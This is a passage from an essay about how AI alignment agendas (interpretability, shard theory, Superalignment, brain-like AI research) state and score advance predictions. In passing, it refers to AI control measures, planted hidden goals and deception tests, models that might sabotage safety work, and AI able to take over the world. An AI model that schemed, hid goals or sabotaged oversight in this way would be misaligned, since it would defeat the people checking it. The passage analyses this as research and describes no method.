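The change also retreats from what enumerative safety promised. With a complete and accurate list of a network's concepts, people might have been able to argue that a model had no dangerous aims. Written descriptions can't support that argument, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not explicitly train them to be faithful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical blog post, adds that the describing model can invent thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which words. DeepMind's team now hopes to gather evidence about particular incidents and no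 longer tries to prove that a model is aligned. People who supported interpretability because they wanted a guarantee have not received one, and better monitors are not a substitute for it.

Some researchers are still pursuing the original aim. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, citing progress towards simpler and more faithful explanations of how networks perform particular tasks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training networks to be easier to understand from the start, and calls this "a very ambitious bet".

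*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Cammarata from the AI company Goodfire, poses a bigger challenge to sparse autoencoders. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of the units he examined have one main function and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons.

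If Cammarata is right, the networks that sparse autoencoders were meant to untangle were not very tangled, and a supporter could say that the method failed because a condition of the bet was false. Unlike the condition behind agent foundations, this one concerns networks that anyone can examine today. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as one job, so they have the same weakness as the accuracy scores of 2024. A more useful check would use a few of his readable neurons to recognise harmful requests in DeepMind's task and compare the results with the linear probe's.

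## Two agendas that stated predictions or deadlines in advance

The test of sparse autoencoders against linear probes was informative because the researchers had said beforehand which method should do better. In conversations that MIRI published in late 2021, Richard Ngo sought similar evidence when he asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what anyone had successfully predicted with expected utility theory. In that theory, an ideal agent gives every possible outcome a value and a probability and takes the action with the best average result. Yudkowsky expected very capable AI to work roughly like this, which was one of his reasons for expecting alignment to fail.

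Ngo and Yudkowsky spent most of an hour on this question. Yudkowsky said there were few such predictions, because people had usually already reached the same conclusions from simpler ideas. He compared expected utility theory with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. That prediction impresses nobody because everybody already knew it. Expected utility theory similarly predicts that people who lose one way of making money to a new regulation will look for another.

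Ngo replied that people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the facts they already have, and that falsifiable predictions are about the only reliable protection against this. Ngo was asking for what Lakatos called novel predictions. Yudkowsky said he would love to have some, but that there were only two examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He compared himself to somebody lost in a forest, who has to guess which way is north and should just be less confident than somebody with a map.

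In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached human-level generality. Yudkowsky couldn't think of much, and said his model was not supposed to yield such predictions "unless there is a rare flash of predictability".

His answer is reasonable as far as it goes. Anyone can predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will end up at the bottom without knowing its path, and a theory about very powerful AI may likewise make no predictions about the years before such AI exists. But if it makes none, nothing that happens in those years can support it, and outsiders have to judge it by its arguments alone, which is what Ngo was worried about.

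Yudkowsky had also argued earlier that AI would improve itself rapidly once it was capable enough. By 2021 companies had made AI much more capable in a simpler way, by using far more computing power. He said that his argument had not been false about its own subject, but "other things were also true and those things happened first on our timeline". Ngo pointed out that the argument had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such premises. Anyone defending failed research as a reasonable bet ex ante needs to state them too.

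Yudkowsky did make one claim that Ngo called a strong prediction. He suspected that neural networks without much general intelligence would remain worse at science than a "village idiot". Today's language models are far better at science than that, but the two men had not agreed on how to measure a network's general intelligence, so Yudkowsky could answer that today's models have more of it than he had in mind. He also had a reason to be vague, because he thought publishing a correct theory of how to build such AI would be harmful, though sealed forecasts would have dealt with that worry.

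### Shard theory and a mouse in a maze

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and others developed in 2022, is the view that training gives an AI system many separate drives, or shards, rather than one goal. Each drive becomes active in situations similar to those where training rewarded it. If this is right, developers might be able to strengthen the drives they want without specifying a single perfect goal.

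Turner's team looked for shards in a small neural network that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and the mouse learned to reach it almost every time. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. The most useful mazes for studying this had a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate.

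In early 2023, before releasing any results, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a list of questions about the network for which he asked readers to give probabilities. He promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive or confirmed his first guesses. The team had recorded its own predictions privately and promised to post them later, so the scores below are for predictions by outside readers, not by the theory's supporters.

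The question closest to shard theory was whether the network had a single goal that it planned for, several goals that depended on context, or "something else weirder". Four readers gave a probability for each answer. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues concluded in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) that the network had several goals. The Brier penalty for a question with three possible answers ranges from 0 to 2, and giving each answer a probability of one third would score 0.67.

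| Reader | One goal | Several goals | Something weirder | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.26 |
| B | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.62 |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1.14 |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.37 |

The evidence for several goals came from about 5,000 mazes with a decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. Mini and colleagues predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the cheese to the decision square, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The mouse's choice therefore depended on the layout of the maze.

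These scores are less reliable than they look, because the people who asked the question also decided the answer. A fifth reader gave "something weirder" a 99% probability and said the probability of several goals would depend on the definition. Asked whether the team would conclude that the network combined a cheese-seeking part with a corner-seeking part, this reader wrote "conclude what you want". The team found mazes where the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner, which a supporter of "something weirder" could cite as evidence.

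Readers A to D gave probabilities of 50%, 65%, 90% and 90% that at least part of what steers the mouse would be stored in an obvious place, where changing a number would change where the mouse goes. This turned out to be true. About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 32,768 numbers arranged in 128 grids, and 11 of these grids track the position of the cheese. When the researchers raised a single number in one grid, the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze. Turner had guessed that this would work, but was so eager to try it that he forgot to write down a probability first.

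This result was the team's most striking, but it provides little evidence about shard theory, because a network with only one goal could also store its target in a place people can find and edit. Reader D, who gave an 80% probability to the network having a single goal, also gave this result a 90% probability.

The four readers also answered a stricter question, whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes by changing no more than 0.01% of the numbers. Their forecasts ranged from 1% to 40%. One number in 32,768 is 0.003%, well under the limit, but the mouse did not always go to the target. The researchers reported how likely it was to take each step towards the target, which averaged about 65% in mazes of 13 by 13 squares when they edited one grid. That figure isn't the share of mazes in which the method worked, so it doesn't show whether the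 method met the 75% threshold.

### The prediction that came from the theory

One prediction did come from shard theory, and Turner proposed the test for it before the project began. A mouse that simply wanted cheese as soon as possible would care how many steps away the cheese was, not how close it was in a straight line. Cheese just behind a wall, for example, can be close in a straight line but many steps away. If nearby cheese activates a cheese-seeking drive, the straight-line distance should also matter after allowing for the number of steps.

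The team's first write-up presented the effect as a main finding. In a follow-up analysis, Grietzer and Turner called the evidence for it weak. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, the predictions were just as accurate without the straight-line distance. Turner said that, in hindsight, he would not have made the effect a headline result. The October 2023 paper again reported it, and added that the paper's findings on behaviour were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks.

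Even a clear result would have supported shard theory only modestly, because Reader B also expected the straight-line distance to matter, without using the theory. Reader B reasoned from how this type of network processes images piece by piece, and the result couldn't have shown which explanation was right.

A commenter on the follow-up analysis expected more capable systems to look less like a collection of drives and more like a planner with one aim, and proposed training DreamerV3, a stronger learning algorithm, on the same mazes. A member of Turner's team replied that they would be "somewhat surprised" if DreamerV3 found the cheese in over 90% of new mazes, compared with about 70% for the original network, and offered to work out odds for a bet. The commenter then offered to bet at even odds that it would. But the team member had also said that shard theory, as applied to language models,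 would not "gain or lose a ton either way", and the discussion ended without a test.

That remark explains why a funder can learn so little about the agenda from the maze forecasts. The agenda's main bet concerned what goals much more capable systems will develop and whether people can influence those goals. Turner's team could have answered every question on the list correctly and still been wrong about that bet.

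The method outlasted the rest of the work. The team recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, and found that subtracting the difference made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. The median probability of going for the cheese at the decision square fell from 81% to 3%. Turner gave a 60% chance that the same method could quickly change a language model's values, lowered it to 35% when some attempts failed, and raised it to 65% a few days later. By 2024 he considered the general idea his most successful prediction, and it had grown into a small research field. Anthropic did something similar when it subtracted the pattern associated with being tested from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

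This is a success for the researchers, and anyone who funded them got something useful. It is much weaker evidence for shard theory, because people can steer a network this way without believing that it contains shards, and the method has spread much further than the theory.

### Superalignment's four years

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set the much larger goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027, four years later. It announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort.

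The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale to align more powerful systems. To make sure the first automated researcher was itself safe, the team would develop a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, check it for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks detected them.

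In some ways this was a better commitment than most alignment researchers have made, because it had a date and addressed the main problem directly. In a footnote, OpenAI said that success would require evidence and arguments that "convince the machine learning and safety community" that the problem had been solved. This is a high standard, though it leaves open who belongs to the community and how many of them have to be convinced. The footnote also said that if the team could not be very confident in its solutions, OpenAI hoped the findings would still help people plan, a fallback that almost any honest research would achieve.

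The announcement called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said the company was optimistic, but it gave no probability of success, so even a clear failure in 2027 would not have shown whether OpenAI's judgment was good. It also gave no dates for intermediate steps, so nobody could say after a year whether the team was on schedule.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, when both of its leaders had decided to leave. Somebody may still solve the problem by July 2027, so people can still score forecasts about that deadline. But neither outcome will show whether the team would have succeeded, because OpenAI ended its work about three years early.

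The team did not get the promised computing power either. That month, half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it received far less than 20%, through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. One of them said that nobody had defined how to calculate the figure. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, which is a quarter as much. It could also mean 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. On that reading, OpenAI owed the team almost nothing in its first ten months and had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team.

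The wording also lets OpenAI say, until 2027, that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts towards the 20%, because OpenAI promised the computing power to the "effort" and expected many teams to contribute. The promise specified a percentage and a period, but was too vague for Fortune's evidence to prove that OpenAI broke it, although the team's members had good reason to feel let down.

The researchers can make a strong version of the ex ante defence. Their plan needed computing power and time, and they got too little of both, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the plan was sound. Their excuse is also easier to check than one about neural networks, because OpenAI has records of how much computing power each team received.

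OpenAI's managers cannot use the same defence, because they controlled both conditions. A supporter of agent foundations can say that nobody at MIRI decided how the rest of the world would build AI, whereas OpenAI decided how to divide its computers. Somebody who joined the team in 2023 needed to estimate the chance that the company would keep its word for four years. If that chance was 30%, the bet was much worse than the announcement suggested, however good the research plan was.

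### What a useful advance prediction needs

The maze questions produced quick answers and some usable scores, but they were only distantly related to shard theory's main bet. OpenAI stated its main bet, then disbanded the team three years before anyone could judge it.

A prediction needs a date, preferably before the people involved are likely to leave or run out of money. Superalignment's four-year deadline, though short for solving superintelligence alignment, was a long time for a company to keep a team together. A group with a distant goal should therefore also predict something it expects to achieve in the first year. Superalignment could have given a date for its new training method, along with a test that outsiders could run.

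A prediction needs a probability because nobody can score words such as "optimistic" and "somewhat surprised". Stating a probability also protects researchers from embarrassment if they fail. A team that gave itself a 20% chance can point to that forecast when critics say it promised success.

A prediction is a useful test only if a rival expects something else. Suppose that a theory's supporters give a result a 90% chance and their rivals give it 80%. If the result occurs, it favours the supporters by only 90 / 80, or about 1.1 to 1. If the supporters give it 70% and the rivals 20%, it favours them by 3.5 to 1. The second forecast is more useful even though the supporters are less sure of it. The same reasoning answers Yudkowsky's difficulty with evolutionary psychology. People already knew that humans enjoy sex, so no rival would have predicted otherwise, and nobody could learn much from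 the prediction.

Finally, it needs a statement of how the result will affect the agenda. If a team would carry on the same way whether or not a prediction came true, the prediction cannot help a funder decide whether to pay for the next year. A reader of Turner's questions made a related point, suggesting that researchers write down what to expect if a particular assumption is true and what to expect if it is false, because otherwise a researcher who gets a prediction wrong can "explain the error away" and keep their favorite assumptions.

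The proposed DreamerV3 test could have met all four requirements. The commenter had already offered a 50% chance that the mouse would find the cheese in over 90% of new mazes. Turner's team might have said 25%, set a six-month deadline, and agreed to stop claiming that their findings apply to stronger learning algorithms if they lost. Success would then have favoured the commenter's estimate by 2 to 1, and failure would have favoured the team's by 1.5 to 1. Neither result would have settled whether shard theory is true of language models.

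Researchers often can't connect early results to a distant goal this neatly. When they can't, they should tell funders that nothing in the next few years will count against the agenda, but they can still set themselves a rule for stopping.

Whoever makes a prediction should also state how to score it if the organization ends the work early. If the prediction is about whether the research plan could succeed, the fair rule is to void it, as forecasters do when a forecast's condition isn't met. If it is about whether backing that team in that company was wise, ending early should count as a failure, because the backers were betting on the company too.

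## Bets still open in 2026 on whether advanced AI will be a language model

Most alignment researchers now study language models. If the first AI capable of taking over the world is something else, their supporters may say what MIRI's supporters say about agent foundations, that the work was a reasonable bet and AI developed differently. Steven Byrnes, who researches alignment at the Astera Institute, is preparing for AI that learns as the human brain does. He will need the same defence if a language model is the first AI capable of taking over. Both sides can still write down their defence before the outcome is known.

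### Whether language-model research would carry over

*Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is an early attempt at such a defence. (LLM means large language model, and x-risk means existential risk, such as human extinction.) Its author was planning to work on language models and wanted to check that the work would still be worth doing if the most dangerous AI was not a language model.

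The author counts an AI as a language model if developers first train it on large amounts of data about the world, not necessarily all text, and then adjust it with further training, using gradient descent. This leaves a wide range of alternatives, such as a language model that gains most of its abilities by updating a memory bank, or an AI that learns to pursue goals before it has learned much about the world.

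Today's research could help directly if people reuse it on an advanced AI that isn't a language model. A test for deception that looks only at an AI's answers should work on any AI that gives answers. Researchers could also repeat experiments in which they deliberately train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether auditors can find it. The author expects a fair amount of interpretability research to carry over too, because a general AI should need only a small part of its knowledge for any one task, which would let researchers look for the few active components. This would be more useful if the approach had a better record on language models, where sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes.

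The research could also help indirectly. People may use language models to build, train and monitor the new AI, and aligned models would be less likely to sabotage that work.

The author also gives reasons for doubt. Research on models' written reasoning is of little use for an AI that doesn't write any. A new AI may also generalise differently, so a questionnaire that detects flattery in language models might not detect it in the new AI. And better-aligned language models could help companies build the dangerous AI sooner. The author did not compare the research with other uses of the same people's time, so the post supports the claim that the work would help, but not that it would be the best use of their time.

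MIRI similarly promised in 2015 that its results would be useful whatever the design. The new promise is easier to check because AI systems that are not language models already exist. The method that Turner's team used to steer its maze-solving network later worked on language models. That transfer was in the opposite direction, but it is encouraging because the post's author had no principled reason to expect this kind of method to carry over. Researchers could now test the promise by trying ten methods developed for language models on game-playing programs trained only by reinforcement learning, and counting how many beat a simple baseline.

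A bigger problem is that people may disagree about whether the condition has come about. One commenter under the post pointed out that developers could add new kinds of layer to a language model and gradually remove the old ones, so there might be no moment at which it stopped being one. Another said that many methods assume only that an AI learns, and some only that it is a program running on a computer. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares AI designs to an evolutionary tree. He thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, as chatbots do, and asks how recent their common ancestor will be. If it is fairly recent, supporters of language models and their critics could both claim to have been right.

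### The worlds in which Anthropic's research matters

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a 2025 list of open problems, describes "future worlds where our research matters". These worlds carry a substantial risk of catastrophe from AI, and the company's alignment team expects AI to have radically transformed them.

This describes the stakes more than the bet. Nearly every alignment agenda matters most if AI is dangerous, so a funder can't use that condition to choose between Anthropic's research and Byrnes's. The condition also doesn't require the dangerous AI to be a language model, although some entries on the list do assume one, such as whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Other entries are much more general, such as AI control, which means surrounding an AI with safeguards strong enough to prevent a catastrophe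 even if the AI tried to cause one.

Anthropic's team gives no probability that future AI will resemble today's, and no result that would lead it to drop an entry from its list. It calls the list a "tasting menu" and includes work it is not doing itself, so treating the list as a research plan would be unfair. But if AI stops reasoning in words, somebody could defend the research on written reasoning by pointing out how general the list was. Anthropic could prevent this by marking which entries need an AI that reasons in words, which need one trained on human data, and which need only a computer program.

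### Byrnes's opposite bet

Byrnes thinks that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that is the key to human intelligence. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he writes that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful, and that nobody knows how it works. He predicts that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent it, and that superintelligence will follow. He does not look forward to this, and compares his work to earthquake safety.

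Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets. This is good evidence that another kind of AI is possible, but not that it will arrive first. For that, he relies on the claim that language models will never become superintelligent, "not soon, not ever". He chose not to argue for this claim in the essay and added that he could be wrong. In 2023 he withheld his reasons because, if they were correct, they might help people build dangerous AI sooner.

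He has since published part of the argument. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) contrasts people, whose brains change over years of study, with a language model whose weights stay fixed after training. The model can consult notes, but Byrnes doubts that notes can replace the changes that come with learning a subject.

He gives two answers when asked why he doesn't work on language models. His "diplomatic" answer is that nobody knows what form human-level AI will take, so researchers should prepare for several, and far fewer people are preparing for the one he works on. His "undiplomatic" answer is that he expects language models to fall short. The first answer needs only a moderate probability that he is right about the brain, but the second needs a high one. If language models succeed, he can, unlike most of MIRI's defenders, fall back on an answer he gave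 beforehand.

Byrnes most recently restated his condition in a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). The original post defined his view as saying that language models would plateau before they could transform the world, or at least slow down so much that another kind of AI would do it first. In the update he regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that chess programs keep improving but will never take over the world, and that language models may likewise keep getting better at some things but always be bad at others that matter more.

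Byrnes presented this as a correction to his wording, and it fits the rest of what he believes. But it makes the condition harder to test. As late as December 2025 he was guessing that language models would plateau, so continued rapid progress was some evidence against him. Under the new wording, such progress counts against him only if it includes the abilities he has in mind. In Lakatos's terms, he protected the hard core of his view by giving up a prediction, though he did so openly and left the old text in place.

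### What would count against him

Byrnes doesn't expect a language model ever to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. A single such company would prove him wrong. In this respect his prediction is better than the opposite one, that language models will eventually succeed, because no number of disappointing years could disprove that.

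In an older comment, Byrnes accepted that inventing a new scientific field would test whether an AI can learn something truly new, but called this "such a high bar as to be unhelpful in practice". He proposed a more modest test in the discussion of his 2026 post. Developers would train a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then give it textbooks on the subject. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not build on what the textbooks teach, because with its weights fixed, it would have to make sense of many unfamiliar, interlocking concepts afresh for every word it wrote, in a limited number of steps.

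Another participant replied that the model could write explanations for itself, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write ones it can use. The participant agreed that current models would fail the test, so running it on one of them would do little to settle the disagreement, which is about future models. The test therefore needs a set date. It would also be expensive, and Byrnes has said filtering the data might be tricky.

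When Byrnes proposed the linear-algebra test, he supported his view by saying that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new concepts. Asking mathematicians again every year may provide evidence that is easier to get. An impressive proof would not be enough to refute him, because a proof can combine known ideas in a new way.

Early signs that brain-like AI is coming will be much harder to find. Byrnes expects it to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. If he is right, its absence from the news in 2028 will be very little evidence that it isn't coming. The LessWrong post also offers little reassurance in his scenario, because its author assumes that the new AI will not be wildly superhuman and that people can train it to do specific things. Researchers who planned to repeat their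 experiments on it might have only weeks to do so.

### Both defences, written before the outcome

A funder who supports both kinds of work could write the defence in December 2026 as follows. Entries marked "stated" come from the researchers, sometimes reworded, and entries marked "illustrative" are invented.

| | Work on language models | Work on brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The first AI able to take over is a language model, as the LessWrong post defines one (definition stated) | The first such AI uses a learning algorithm like the cortex's (stated) |
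| Probability | 65% (illustrative) | 20% (illustrative) |
| Sign that it is coming about | A language model builds a $1 billion-a-year company alone (feat stated by Byrnes) by the end of 2028 (date illustrative) | Language models released by the end of 2028 still fail the linear-algebra test (test stated, date illustrative) |
| Sign that it is not | No such company by the end of 2035 (illustrative) | A language model passes the test by the end of 2028 (illustrative) |
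| Success if the condition holds | Methods that AI developers find useful for making future systems safe (stated by Anthropic) | Pseudocode for a reward function and training environment, or a proof that no solution exists (stated) |
| Share of the budget | 72% (illustrative) | 11% (illustrative) |
| Result that would end the work | An AI that does not learn mainly from human data beats language models at most unfamiliar tasks (illustrative) | A language model passes the test and then builds the company (illustrative) |

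The remaining 15% is for other designs. Byrnes would choose very different probabilities, since he gave language models "pretty low weight" in 2023, but he has not published a number.

If the benefit of an agenda rises by the same amount each time its budget doubles, and work on brain-like AI is half as likely to succeed as the rest, the best split of funding is in proportion to 65, 10 and 15, or 72%, 11% and 17%. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. If he is roughly right, a funder who believes the numbers in the table should fund more work on the alternatives. The alternatives would need less extra funding if most research on language models carried over to other kinds of AI, but Byrnes thinks little of it applies to his scenario.

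The funder can also work out beforehand how much each sign should change the odds. Language models start as the favourite by 65 to 20, or 3.25 to 1. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of appearing by the end of 2028 if language models are going to get there first, and a 1% chance if brain-like AI is. If it appears, the odds rise to 65 to 1. If it doesn't, they fall only to 2.6 to 1, and language-model researchers can fairly say that little has changed. But if the funder gave the company an 80% chance of appearing by the end of 2035 in the first case, and still 1% in the second, its absence by then would make brain-like AI the favourite by about 3 to 2. The later deadline matters most for the defence, because without it researchers could always acceptably answer that the company hasn't appeared yet.

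Faster progress on technical problems such as training a small neural network quickly or playing chess by computer would hardly count against Byrnes's agenda, though a funder might take it as a sign that language models will soon take over AI research. Byrnes already expects language models to be useful research tools, and he has said that it matters little for his work whether people or language models invent the next kind of AI. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tracks records on seven such problems. METR found no clear acceleration in any of them by August, although discoveries in mathematics and of software vulnerabilities had sped up.

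Anthropic's definition of success also needs to be stricter, since a developer may find a method useful even if it does little for safety. The funder could ask outsiders to plant hidden goals in 20 models and count how many of those goals the method finds.

### Whether such commitments punish exploration

Researchers could object that a table like this rewards people for choosing work with predictable results. Byrnes's career shows how. In 2024 he mostly did neuroscience, which he found much easier and more satisfying than alignment. In 2025 he turned to the alignment problem itself because he thought it mattered more, and he compared the year to wading through waist-deep mud. If his funder had paid him for correctly predicting what he would find in 2025, he would have done better to stay with neuroscience.

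The funder can avoid this by committing to a review date and a set of review questions, without saying what the researcher must find by then. Byrnes already does part of this. In December 2024 and December 2025, he published a review of his year and a plan for the next. In the second review, he admitted that both of his general approaches had severe, possibly unsolvable problems, and he invited anyone who thought he should spend 2026 differently to explain why.

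A weakness of his review, though, is that he conducts it himself and has not said what would make him stop. His plan for 2026 was the same as his plan for 2025. To keep his spirits up, he had been listing things he thought he had learned, and the list had grown long. Soares also felt less confused every week in 2019, but a year later he said MIRI's programme had largely failed. A list is better evidence than a feeling if other people can check the entries, but someone who reads widely will learn many things every year whether or not their research agenda is working.

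A stricter review would have an outside reviewer and a default outcome. For example, Byrnes's funder could agree to halve his grant at the end of 2028 unless the reviewer concludes that someone starting then should still choose this problem. The reviewer would check whether any of the signs had appeared and whether the year's work was still relevant to the reward function Byrnes set out to design. Byrnes could work on anything he liked until then, and a year of dead ends would not count against him if they had ruled out approaches others would otherwise have tried.

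This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a reviewer with few results to look at must rely on judgment and may lose patience too early. The funder can reduce that risk by scheduling the first review later for more exploratory work. Language-model researchers could adopt the same rule, and some have already suggested a date. Anthropic's interpretability team said in December 2026 that it would give more weight to work that should improve safety within 18 months, so outsiders could reasonably ask in June 2028 which of that work had done so.
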